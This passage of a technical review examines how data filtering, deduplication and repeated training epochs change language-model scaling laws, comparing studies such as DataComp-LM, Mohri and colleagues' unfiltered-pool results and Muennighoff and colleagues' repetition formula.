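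The appendix makes it unlikely that the collapse of the floor alone explains the differences, but it does not rule out other explanations, such as the use of perplexity, the training of the smallest runs or the formula itself. When the researchers fitted the effect of model size separately at each dataset size, α changed systematically with the amount of data. Even one dataset therefore has no single α in this formula, which agrees with the coupling between model size and data that *Skaling* describes.

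### The hundredfold saving from deduplication

Removing exact duplicates reduced the text to 83% of its original size and, Ardalani and colleagues report, made training 100 times more compute-efficient. The largest run on filtered text, with 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. Their chart of the efficiency gain runs from 10^21 to 10^35 FLOPs, so almost everything in it is extrapolation. The paper does not give the compute or the loss at which they measured the gain.

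The constants for the text before and after deduplication imply a compute multiplier that grows with scale. At 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, training on the text with duplicates takes about 13 times as much compute to match training on the deduplicated text. At about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, the compute used to train Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the multiplier is about 35. By about 4 × 10^30 FLOPs it is infinite, because the deduplicated curve has fallen below 0.50, the lowest value the other curve can reach.

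This growth comes from the floor, which dropped from 0.50 to 0.05 with deduplication. The compute exponent got worse, falling from 0.119 to 0.107. If both datasets had the same floor, the multiplier would fall from about 5 at the largest run to about 2 at the scale of Llama 3.1, and would eventually drop below 1. The forecast therefore depends on the floor, which is the constant that the runs determine least well, and a floor of 0.05 counts as collapsed under the appendix's definition.

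Even within the range of the runs, the difference between the two fits is hard to believe. At 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, they differ by 0.44 nats, if the curves are perplexities. According to the starting constants, training the same model on unlimited data would lower its loss by 0.46 nats, so deleting a sixth of the text would lower the loss almost as much as adding unlimited text. More likely, the two fits differ in something besides the duplicates, such as the test text or the sizes of the runs.

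The paper's other compute reductions are not consistent with each other either. It reports that removing exact duplicates reduces compute by a factor of 100, and that removing near-duplicates as well reduces it by a further factor of 10. Together these would make a factor of 1,000, but the paper reports 300. The figures can all be correct only if the researchers measured them at different losses, because the ratio between two curves that are not parallel changes with the loss.

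### The best split between parameters and data

An earlier report had linked data quality to a scaling exponent, though not to the slope of the loss. According to *ScalingFilter* (2024), the developers of DeepSeek LLM (2024) compared datasets of known quality and found that better data raised the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the optimal model size and C is compute. A larger share of any additional compute should then go into model size rather than more tokens. *ScalingFilter* used this observation to build a filter that scores a text by the ratio between the perplexities that two language models give it.

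Ardalani and colleagues found the opposite on QualityPajama. They estimated a at 0.48 for the starting text and between 0.30 and 0.34 for the four filtered sets, so filtered text favors smaller models and more tokens. The two studies used different data and defined quality differently, and each result may hold for its own datasets. Because a depends only on the ratio of the two loss exponents, neither result shows whether the loss falls faster with compute.

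For a budget like that of Llama 3.1, the fitted optimal number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of up to 182 between filters. Much of this gap comes from extrapolation. The optimal ratio scales as C^(1−2a), so the difference between the highest and lowest values of a widens the gap about 34-fold between the largest run and that budget. The choice of formula can have a similar effect. When *Skaling* compared the additive and coupled formulas on the same set of runs, their optimal ratios differed by a factor of 100 at the compute of frontier models.

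Ardalani and colleagues also cite the DeepSeek developers' suggestion that Kaplan and colleagues disagreed with Hoffmann and colleagues partly because their training data differed. Data may affect the exponent a, but Porian and colleagues removed the disagreement without changing the data.

### An exponent belongs to a training set and a test set

Using outside test text keeps a study from rewarding filters for making the test easier, but the exponent may then depend on the test text as well as the training data. Ardalani and colleagues ranked the 14 filtered datasets by exponent on each test set, and the average correlation between rankings from different test sets was only 0.46 for α and 0.32 for β. For rewritten text, it was 0.76 for α and 0.91 for β. Some of the disagreement about filters is probably fitting error, since filtering changes text less than rewriting does. But the rankings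 could differ between test sets even with perfect fits.

The memorising learner from *A Tale of Tails* shows why. Its exponent is (s−1)/s′, where s and s′ measure how fast item frequencies fall in the test and training text. When both are 1.5, the exponent is 1/3. Testing the same models on text with more rare items (s = 1.3) lowers it to 0.2. The exponent therefore depends on how often items occur in the test text as well as in the training text.

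Ardalani and colleagues looked for a simpler relation between the exponents and the frequencies of single tokens in the training text. They found almost no correlation for β (−0.005) and a weak negative one for α (−0.37). The set with near-duplicates removed and the set with only low-PageRank pages have nearly identical frequency slopes, but their β values are 0.24 and 0.18. These results count against the idea that a filter changes the exponent by changing how often words occur. They are weaker evidence against theories based on larger patterns, which single tokens do not capture. Errors in the fitted exponents could also hide a real relation.

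Filtering out a single subject demonstrates this more directly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained a classifier to mark medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. For comparison, they discarded whole documents that a second classifier had marked as medical.

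They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, increasing the data in step with model size, and tuned the learning rate with a method designed to carry over between sizes. They then measured each model's loss on medical articles and compared its training compute with what an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss. The largest model used over 7,000 times as much compute as the unfiltered model when medical tokens were replaced, and about 30 times as much when documents were discarded.

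The slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filtering. Rathi and Radford interpret this as a smaller scaling exponent on medical text, and their plots of loss against compute show a shallower slope for it. On text about other subjects, the filtered models stayed much closer to the unfiltered ones. On multiple-choice tests, the largest models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. They scored slightly lower than the unfiltered models in biology and no lower in other subjects. One recipe can therefore have very different slopes on different test sets.

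A constant error rate in the classifier would not explain the growth. If the filter missed a random tenth of the medical tokens at every scale, the model would have a tenth as much medical text, and the slowdown would stay roughly constant. But a higher floor, meaning the lowest loss the model can reach, would explain the growth just as well as a smaller exponent would. Removing medical text makes the training distribution a worse predictor of medical articles, which raises the floor on those articles by the formula behind Ardalani and colleagues' target. Rathi and Radford describe the slopes of the total loss, without subtracting a floor, so these slopes can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

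The figure of 7,000 also depends on extrapolation, in this case to smaller models. When data grow in proportion to model size, the largest of these models takes about 900 times the compute of the smallest. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would be smaller than any of them, so the researchers must have extended the baseline below the range they tested. The direction of the result is much more reliable than the number, because the gap also widened with scale for document filtering, where the slowdown was well within that range.

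## Filters that help at small compute and hurt at large compute

Rathi and Radford filtered their data to remove one subject. Most developers instead filter to get a better model from a given amount of compute, and they often discard more than 90% of the pool. This does little harm as long as the remaining text lasts for a whole training run. With a larger compute budget, the text runs out and the developer has to repeat it or loosen the filter. The filter that was best for small runs can then be worse than a looser one.

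### Gains at a fixed budget

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for training sets. Participants filter the same raw text from Common Crawl and train models with fixed code and settings, so only the data differ. The researchers' own entry, DCLM-Baseline, applies the cleaning rules from an older dataset, RefinedWeb, then removes duplicates and keeps the text that a small classifier rates highest. It contains 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens of raw text, or 1.6%.

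A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open data, with 40% less compute. Averaged over 53 tasks, it performed about as well as Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. Other developers built those two models, so the data were not the only difference. In a cleaner comparison within the benchmark, changing only the filtering model moved MMLU accuracy between 35% and 44% for models of the same size trained on 280 billion tokens.

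FineWeb-Edu came out in the same month. To build it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used a classifier to pick the most educational 1.3 trillion tokens from a cleaned set of 15 trillion. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that training on this subset gave much better results on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The team tested each cleaning step by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens. Surprisingly, removing near-duplicates across all 96 crawls barely helped, and in one old crawl the 10% of the text that was kept was worse than the 90% that was removed. So the large saving that Ardalani and colleagues report for deduplication is unlikely to hold generally.

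Li and colleagues also checked whether small runs predict which dataset will be best in larger ones. Across ten curation methods, scores for models with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at about 400 million and 0.98 with scores at 3 billion. But the benchmark gives larger models larger pools of text, so it cannot show what happens when good text runs out. At every scale the pool has about 57 times as many tokens as the training run, so a filter that keeps 1.6% of the pool leaves almost enough tokens to train without repeating any.

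### Image-text pairs seen more than thirty times

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a fixed pool of 128 million pairs from the web, using increasing amounts of compute. One filter, modeled on the rule used to build the public image-text dataset LAION, kept only the pairs that an existing CLIP model rated as a good match, about 10% of the pool.

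After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the filtered data gave accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher than the unfiltered pool, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, each filtered pair had been used about 32 to 35 times (the paper gives both numbers), and each pair in the full pool three or four times. Longer training also favored looser filtering. When the researchers ranked the pool with T-MARS, which scores how well an image and its caption match after masking any text in the image, the best share to keep rose from the top 10% at 32 million samples to the top 30% at 640 million.

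Goyal and colleagues describe the decline with a scaling law whose exponent shrinks on every pass. On fresh data the error is

y = a·n^b + d

Here n is the number of samples seen, d is the floor, and b is negative, so the scaling exponent is −b. On the next passes, b decays with a half-life of τ passes:

b₍k+1₎ = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

The error after k passes is then

y₍k₎ = a·n₁^(b₁)·(n₂/n₁)^(b₂)·…·(n₍k₎/n₍k−1₎)^(b₍k₎) + d

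where n₍j₎ is the number of samples seen by the end of pass j. The researchers divided the top 40% of the pool into four subsets of 12.8 million pairs, trained on each for up to ten passes and fitted the formula to the error on ImageNet. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best subset and −0.10 for the worst, and −0.14 for web data overall. The exponent of the best subset fell below 0.10 after the fourth pass, which implies a half-life of roughly four passes. With τ = 4, the formula gives these exponents for the best subset:

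| Pass | Samples seen by its end (millions) | Exponent during the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 38.4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.04 |

An unfiltered pool with an exponent of 0.14 would be on its first pass the whole time. The filtered curve is therefore steeper than the unfiltered one at first and flatter from the third pass on, well before the two cross. Between 12.8 and 128 million samples, the filtered pool's reducible error would fall by 34% if the first-pass exponent of 0.18 held, but only by 22% under the formula with decay. The unfiltered pool's would fall by 28%.

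The flattening is well supported because the researchers saw the curves cross, but the evidence for the steeper start is weaker. They fitted a single coefficient a to all the subsets, reasoning that it depends on the task and not on the data. If one subset were better by a constant factor at every size, this fit could represent the advantage only as a larger exponent (or a different half-life or floor). The range of exponents from 0.10 to 0.18 is therefore partly a product of the formula, and the experiment does not test whether better pairs have a steeper slope.

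The formula did make useful predictions. According to the theory, merging p equal subsets averages their exponents and multiplies the half-life by p, since the model returns to each pair less often. Using only the fits to the separate subsets, Goyal and colleagues predicted that the top 10% would be best up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that. Results from models trained on the merged subsets agreed well with the predicted curves. They did not establish whether the constants hold for a much larger pool. They note that the crossover might come later with a larger pool, because CLIP training compares each pair with many others and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the pool.

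In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on up to 2 billion LAION pairs and compared them with OpenAI's models, which have the same architectures and similar training recipes but were trained on private data. The two families scaled differently, which Cherti and colleagues attribute to the training data. According to Goyal and colleagues, the fitted exponent was larger for OpenAI's data. Because outsiders cannot examine that data, they cannot tell which property was responsible. Repetition also affects the slopes. The longest training runs used 34 billion samples, at least 17 passes over the LAION pairs, and Goyal and colleagues found that a scaling law that ignores the declining utility of repeated data was a poor fit for models trained on small datasets.

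### The unfiltered pool against five filters

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied how low a language model's loss can get when it is trained on a given pool of text with unlimited compute. They randomly sampled about 670 million tokens from the raw Common Crawl text that Li and colleagues used and made five filtered versions of the sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of the pool | Tokens (millions) |
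|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best of those pages, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, from 15 million parameters upward, and varied the number of training steps until the loss stopped improving or the compute ran out. They also tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting when text repeats.

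Mohri and colleagues conclude that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter". As compute increased in their experiments, the unfiltered pool went from the worst choice to the best. With 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool had a higher loss than those trained with the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, and the gap seemed unlikely ever to close. From 330 million parameters upward, training on the unfiltered pool gave a lower loss than all five filters after enough steps, and larger models reached this crossover earlier. The lowest loss, 3.37 nats, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool.

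The test text makes this result stronger. The researchers averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of machine-written educational texts. All three are much cleaner than raw Common Crawl, so the test, if anything, favoured the filters. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered 670 million tokens outperformed DCLM-Baseline even after the researchers increased the DCLM-Baseline set from 14 million tokens to 100 million. They did this because 14 million tokens might be far too few for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. The larger set had more tokens than the RefinedWeb version, and producing it would normally take a raw pool of nearly 5 billion tokens. The result covers only these five filters. A better one could exist, and the researchers could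 not search all possible subsets.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then added low-quality text to the pool. In one test, they added documents made of words drawn from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 random letter strings. In another, they took more pages from Common Crawl, shuffled the words within each page, and added the shuffled text in amounts up to eight times the size of the original pool.

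Both kinds of junk, shuffled pages and random strings, raised the loss of the smallest model, however long it trained. The gap shrank for larger models. At 330 million parameters and about 11 billion training tokens, the pools with shuffled pages gave a lower loss than the clean pool, except for the one with eight times as much junk as ordinary text, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. The pools with random strings mostly came close to the clean pool's loss but didn't improve on it.

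The shuffled pages still contained new information because they came from outside the pool. For example, a shuffled sentence about France still has "Paris" near "France". The comparison also favours adding almost any text, because training on 11 billion tokens takes about 16 passes over the original pool, and with the extra pages the model repeated each document less often. Mohri and colleagues suggest a regularising effect of this sort for one case in which a small amount of random strings lowered the loss.

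These results make it more likely that the model in Subramanyam and colleagues' C4 experiment was too small to handle the noise. They also fit Ru and colleagues' view that a model can separate gibberish from real text. The advantage of the shuffled data disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model cannot separate the two because nothing yet shows whether the words will be in order.

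### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

A sample of 670 million tokens is far smaller than the real web, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison of the raw pool with RefinedWeb, using pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each pool size and model size, they looked for the number of training tokens at which training on the raw pool beat the model's best result on RefinedWeb with any amount of training.

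The crossover, where training on the raw pool overtakes training on filtered data, came much later for larger pools. A model with 1 billion parameters reached it after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three over a pool of 2 billion and ten over a pool of 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models reached the crossover in fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters reached it with the smallest pool but showed no sign of ever reaching it with the 10-billion-token pool.

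The researchers extrapolated this pattern to all 240 trillion tokens, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes over the pool. In both cases, they estimated a crossover near 10^30 FLOPs, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 they give for the largest current training runs. They also cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10^29 FLOPs by 2030.

The two methods give similar compute estimates but imply different training runs. At that budget, training on 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and some 42 passes over the pool, while training for four passes implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate's order of magnitude could easily be wrong, partly because it extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested. Each fitted line also has only one point per model size, and some of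 those points are extrapolated from runs that had not yet crossed, so the near-perfect fit (R² above 0.99) is weak support.

The rate at which the crossover compute grows with pool size may be more useful than the 10^30 FLOPs endpoint. With four passes, a model with 1 billion parameters would cross at a pool of about 3 billion tokens, which takes 7 × 10^19 FLOPs. The crossover for 240 trillion tokens is at 10^30 FLOPs, so the crossover compute grows roughly as the square of the pool size. By the same rule, a developer with only 10 trillion raw tokens would reach the crossover at around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOPs, three times the largest runs in the researchers' comparison. Filtering would then stop helping at much lower compute for a developer with little text, for instance in a less common language, than for one with the whole of Common Crawl.

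### Why a large model can absorb bad text

Mohri and colleagues explain their results with a simple linear model. The data come from k tasks whose inputs do not overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. The model predicts outputs with a matrix of rank r, which limits how many tasks it can learn. They prove that the lowest achievable error is

σ₍r+1₎² + σ₍r+2₎² + … + noise

where the σ's are singular values, in decreasing order, that measure how much each independent part of the problem contributes. A model with a rank of at least k learns everything, so extra tasks do no harm. A smaller model has to leave out the parts with the smallest singular values. These values grow with a task's frequency, so if junk makes up most of the data, a small model will tend to learn the junk and leave out rarer useful material. For such a model, filtering helps.

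This explains how the small models behave and why the large ones are not harmed. It does not explain why poor text would improve a large model, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. The theorem also assumes that good and bad text can be told apart perfectly, which is what makes junk harmless.

A second model in the appendix covers false text, which looks just like true text. Here the model answers a question by a vote among similar training examples. Let P be the share of the vote for the right answer, and suppose a filter keeps a share c of the correct examples and a share w of the wrong ones. Filtering then lowers the loss by

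−ln(P + (1 − P)·w/c)

which is positive only if w is smaller than c. A filter that is strict enough to remove nearly all the relevant examples can push c close to zero and make the answer worse. If P is already high, even a perfect filter gains little. The researchers had a language model check pages related to exam questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. If all those pages counted equally, P would be 0.94 and the largest possible gain 0.07 nats. This was a brief check on a few subjects with rare keywords, and it would miss topics on which falsehoods are common.

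The researchers list further limits. They tested only dense transformers, in which every parameter is active for every token, and used no synthetic data, special data ordering or training after the first stage. Their text predates 2023, so it contains little machine-written material. Duplicates are also rarer in a small sample than in all of Common Crawl.

### Repeating the filtered text

A developer who runs out of filtered text can repeat it instead of loosening the filter. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested this with DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of RefinedWeb documents by classifier score. At several compute budgets, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over the ten times larger RefinedWeb with the same total number of training tokens, provided they raised the weight decay. The table shows their results for models with 12.6 billion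 parameters trained on 252 billion tokens. Scores are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the default weight decay, ten passes over the same text were 0.061 points worse than fresh text, and doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that gap. A comparison that kept the default would have placed the crossover too early and wrongly attributed the effect of poor weight decay to the filter. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay for this reason, so this mistake does not explain their result.

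The two papers seem to disagree because they tested different amounts of compute relative to the pool. The runs in the table took about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, some 30 times the compute at which Mohri and colleagues' model with 1 billion parameters reached its crossover on a pool of 10 billion tokens. But Fang and colleagues had enough RefinedWeb text for a full run without repeating any of it, so they didn't test the case where the larger dataset has to be repeated too. They expect the order to reverse in that case, with a few passes over RefinedWeb beating many passes over DCLM-Baseline. They also found that larger models tolerate less repetition for the same number of tokens, which agrees with Mohri and colleagues' finding that larger models cross over earlier.

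Repeating only the best documents is a compromise between the two. Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens chosen from DCLM-Baseline. When the supply was ample, the best method was to take one copy of each top-ranked document, which scored 46.1 on the 22 tasks (now out of 100), against 44.4 for a random selection. When they cut the supply to 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, a wider selection with up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others did slightly better than using only the top documents (41.2 against 40.4). The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it agrees with the other experiments, in which the best filter was looser when text was scarcer.

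They also found that a larger crawl contains less new text than its size suggests. Near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version made from 20 times as much of Common Crawl. The crossover estimate of 10^30 FLOPs comes from small samples with few duplicates, so the full pool may behave like a smaller one and reach the crossover with less compute.

### What a quality classifier selects

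The location of a crossover also depends on what the researchers measure, because a filter can improve one measure and worsen another. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the kind of classifier behind DCLM-Baseline. A developer trains it to tell a small, trusted set of documents from ordinary web text and then keeps the web pages that look most like the trusted set. An ideal classifier ranks each page by the ratio

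p(page in trusted set) / p(page in web text)

A page can therefore score highly because it is common in the trusted set or because it is rare on the web.

The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with increasing strictness, always using enough text to avoid repetition. As filtering became stricter, accuracy on the easier half of ARC generally rose, but the loss on the trusted set usually fell at first and then rose. For two trusted sets, the strictest filter gave a higher loss than no filter. When the researchers split one trusted set into tenths by classifier score, stricter filtering kept lowering the loss on the top tenth but sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The classifier had in effect filtered the trusted set too, and the part it favoured was closest to the benchmark.

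In another experiment, a model trained on the top 1% of web text, as ranked by a classifier, scored 53.8%, while a model trained on the "high-quality" set used to train that classifier scored 50.1%. That set was also web text, the top 20% according to an earlier classifier, so the experiment mostly compares a strict filter with a looser one and does not show that filtered web text beats carefully written documents.

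Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of quality: training on the cleaner text should give a lower loss even on the dirtier text. A model trained perfectly on the dirtier text would already have the lowest possible loss on it, so any such advantage must come from the cleaner text being easier to learn from, and more training should shrink it. In experiments that scrambled some of the documents, the cleaner text mostly passed the test, and fitted scaling laws showed that the advantage persisted across model sizes but narrowed as the number of training tokens grew. Text selected by the quality classifier did not pass. The classifier's benefit came from choosing text that suits the benchmarks, and it need not fade at the same rate as an advantage in loss. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss, while Fang and colleagues mainly measured benchmark accuracy, so the same filter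 could have a different crossover on each measure.

### Two kinds of crossover

The curves for filtered and unfiltered text can cross because their exponents differ or because the filtered text runs out. If the exponents differ, the crossover stays at the same scale however much raw text the developer has, and each curve keeps the same slope on both sides of it. If the filtered text runs out, the crossover moves when the pool of raw text changes size. Repeating the comparison with a larger pool can distinguish the two causes. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the crossover moved to far more training tokens as the pool grew, which points to a shortage of filtered text rather than a fixed difference in exponent.

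The slope of a filtered dataset's scaling curve therefore depends on the compute range used to measure it. The curve can be at least as steep as the unfiltered one while most of the text is new to the model, but it is nearly flat after many passes over the same text. Fitting the early range overestimates later progress, while a fit to the late range makes a good filter look useless. The scaling laws for QualityPajama all come from runs without repeated data, so their forecasts for much larger budgets hold only if the supply of filtered text also grows.

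A developer who loosens the filter as compute grows gets a third curve, made up of the best filtering choice at each budget. Where any one filter has begun to run out of text, this curve falls more steeply than that filter's own curve. The steeper slope comes from changing the recipe, and it lasts only until the developer stops filtering altogether. After that, the developer has to repeat text from the unfiltered pool too.

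## Training on repeated data

A developer who has used all the available text can train for longer by repeating it. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law does not cover this case, because its D is the number of training tokens, each seen about once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues extended the law to several epochs by estimating how much new text would help the model as much as the repeated text does.

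### How the value of a token decays

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports results from more than 400 models, with 10 million to about 9 billion parameters, trained on subsets of C4. Some experiments fixed the amount of unique text and increased the compute. Others fixed the compute and replaced new text with repeats. The largest comparison used a model with 8.7 billion parameters and about 178 billion training tokens. Four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one pass over all new text.

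Their formula assumes that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed share δ less than the one before, so successive passes are worth 1, 1 − δ, (1 − δ)² and so on. Adding these up, and replacing the sum with a smooth approximation, gives the effective data

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and R\* is a decay constant equal to (1 − δ)/δ. D′ replaces D in the scaling law, so the data term becomes B·(D′)^(−β).

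A fit to 182 runs gave R\* = 15.4, so each repetition is worth about 6% less than the last. D′ cannot exceed (1 + R\*)·U, or 16.4 times the unique text, however long training lasts. The value of another pass falls to half that of a fresh one after about 11 repetitions and to 37% after R\* repetitions, although the paper describes R\* as roughly a half-life.

A matching formula discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text. Its decay constant is only 5.3, so a developer with limited text should increase epochs faster than model size. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs. Their recommended model had 27% fewer parameters than the model sized by the one-pass law and reached a lower loss.

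### 100 billion tokens, seen up to 64 times

The table applies the formula to 100 billion unique tokens, using the paper's constants for C4 (B = 1,488 and β = 0.353). It leaves out the model-size term.

| Passes | Total tokens (billions) | Effective tokens (billions) | Data term (nats) | Data term if all tokens were new | Slope against total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.195 | 0.195 | −0.35 |
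| 4 | 400 | 373 | 0.122 | 0.119 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 | 0.085 | 0.073 | −0.20 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 1,613 | 0.073 | 0.045 | −0.02 |

Four passes over the same data give a loss 0.003 nats higher than new text would. Going from 16 passes to 64 takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by only 0.012 nats, and any number of further passes would lower it by less than another 0.001 nats.

The last column is the slope of the data term on logarithmic axes. Differentiating the formula gives

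slope = −β·(D/D′)·e^(−R/R\*)

where D is the total number of tokens, repeats included. β is the same in every row. The slope falls towards zero because D′ stops growing.

If the developer instead always makes 16 passes and collects more text, D′ is always 66% of the total, and the loss again falls with slope −β. A fixed number of passes multiplies the data by a constant, so it changes only the coefficient. In the formula that Goyal and colleagues fitted to image-text pairs, the exponent shrinks with each pass, but enlarging the pool at a fixed number of passes still gives the first-pass exponent if the half-life stays the same.

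These results cannot show that repetition leaves β unchanged, because Muennighoff and colleagues fixed β and the other constants at their one-pass values and fitted only the two decay constants. R\* also depends on the rest of the formula. When they let only the data lose value, and not the excess parameters, R\* fell from 15.4 to 2.9, and the fit was only slightly worse (R² of 0.74 against 0.78). They also left out runs they identified as overfitting, because in their formula extra passes can be useless but never harmful.

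### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied the overfitting that the formula leaves out. They fixed the training data at 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the loss eventually rose with more passes over the data and with more parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each.

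They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for every model size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05·N^(−1.02), with N in billions of parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues had expected suitable regularisation to prevent the overfitting, and here it did. The best single models made only 8 or 16 passes over the data, so the improvement did not come from more repetition.

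Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models trained on the same text with different random seeds. The table shows each recipe's estimated lowest loss and its data multiplier, which is how many times more unique text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Lowest loss with 200 million tokens | Data multiplier |
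|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned size and passes | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best models the researchers actually trained had multipliers of 2.09 for a single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five.

To see whether the advantage depends on scale, they repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted loss against unique tokens. All three recipes had exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96, so the recipes differ almost entirely in their coefficients. With a floor of about 1.9 and an exponent of 0.235, lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 nats cuts the data term by about a third, which at any scale has the same effect as using roughly five times as much data.

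This is the most direct test of the data exponent among the repetition experiments, but it is rough. Each fit estimates three constants from four dataset sizes that span a factor of eight. For the ensembles, each of the four points comes from two successive extrapolations. A modest difference in exponent could easily have gone unnoticed.

The parameter exponent of 1.02 is much larger than the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, but the two values come from different experiments, and the standard recipe gave no power law in model size to serve as a baseline here. The new fit also uses only four model sizes. Even if the value is right, it describes how fast larger models approach a loss limit set by the data, which is 3.43 nats for this recipe.

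Kim and colleagues also continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain comes from better training settings, because the 73-billion-token run kept its original ones. At 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

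### Diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Each pass over a document hides a different set of tokens, so the model gets new prediction tasks from the same text.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens from C4, for up to 800 epochs. They fitted the repetition formula to both kinds and found an R\* of about 500 for diffusion (the paper gives both 494 and 513) and 31 for autoregressive models. By the formula, training a diffusion model for 100 passes over the same text is worth about 91 passes over new text. That is nearly the same proportion as the formula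 gives for four passes with an autoregressive model when R\* is 15.4.

With 100 million unique tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Diffusion did far worse in a single pass, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07 at the model size and amount of data that one-pass scaling laws recommend. It therefore needs much more compute to reach a lower loss on the same text. The compute at which the two methods have equal loss grew as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. If this crossover always came after the same number of passes, with the same number of parameters per unique token, compute would grow as U². The fitted exponent is therefore close to what a fixed limit on useful repetition would produce. For a trillion unique tokens, the fit puts the crossover at about 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, but this extrapolates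 from datasets at least 10,000 times smaller.

To find the cause of the difference, the researchers also tried changing how an autoregressive model is trained. Hiding some input tokens or randomly dropping part of its attention did not improve its loss. Training it to predict the tokens in several different orders lowered the loss, and with 16 orders it came close to the diffusion model. The decay constant thus depends on how many different prediction tasks a recipe creates from the same text.

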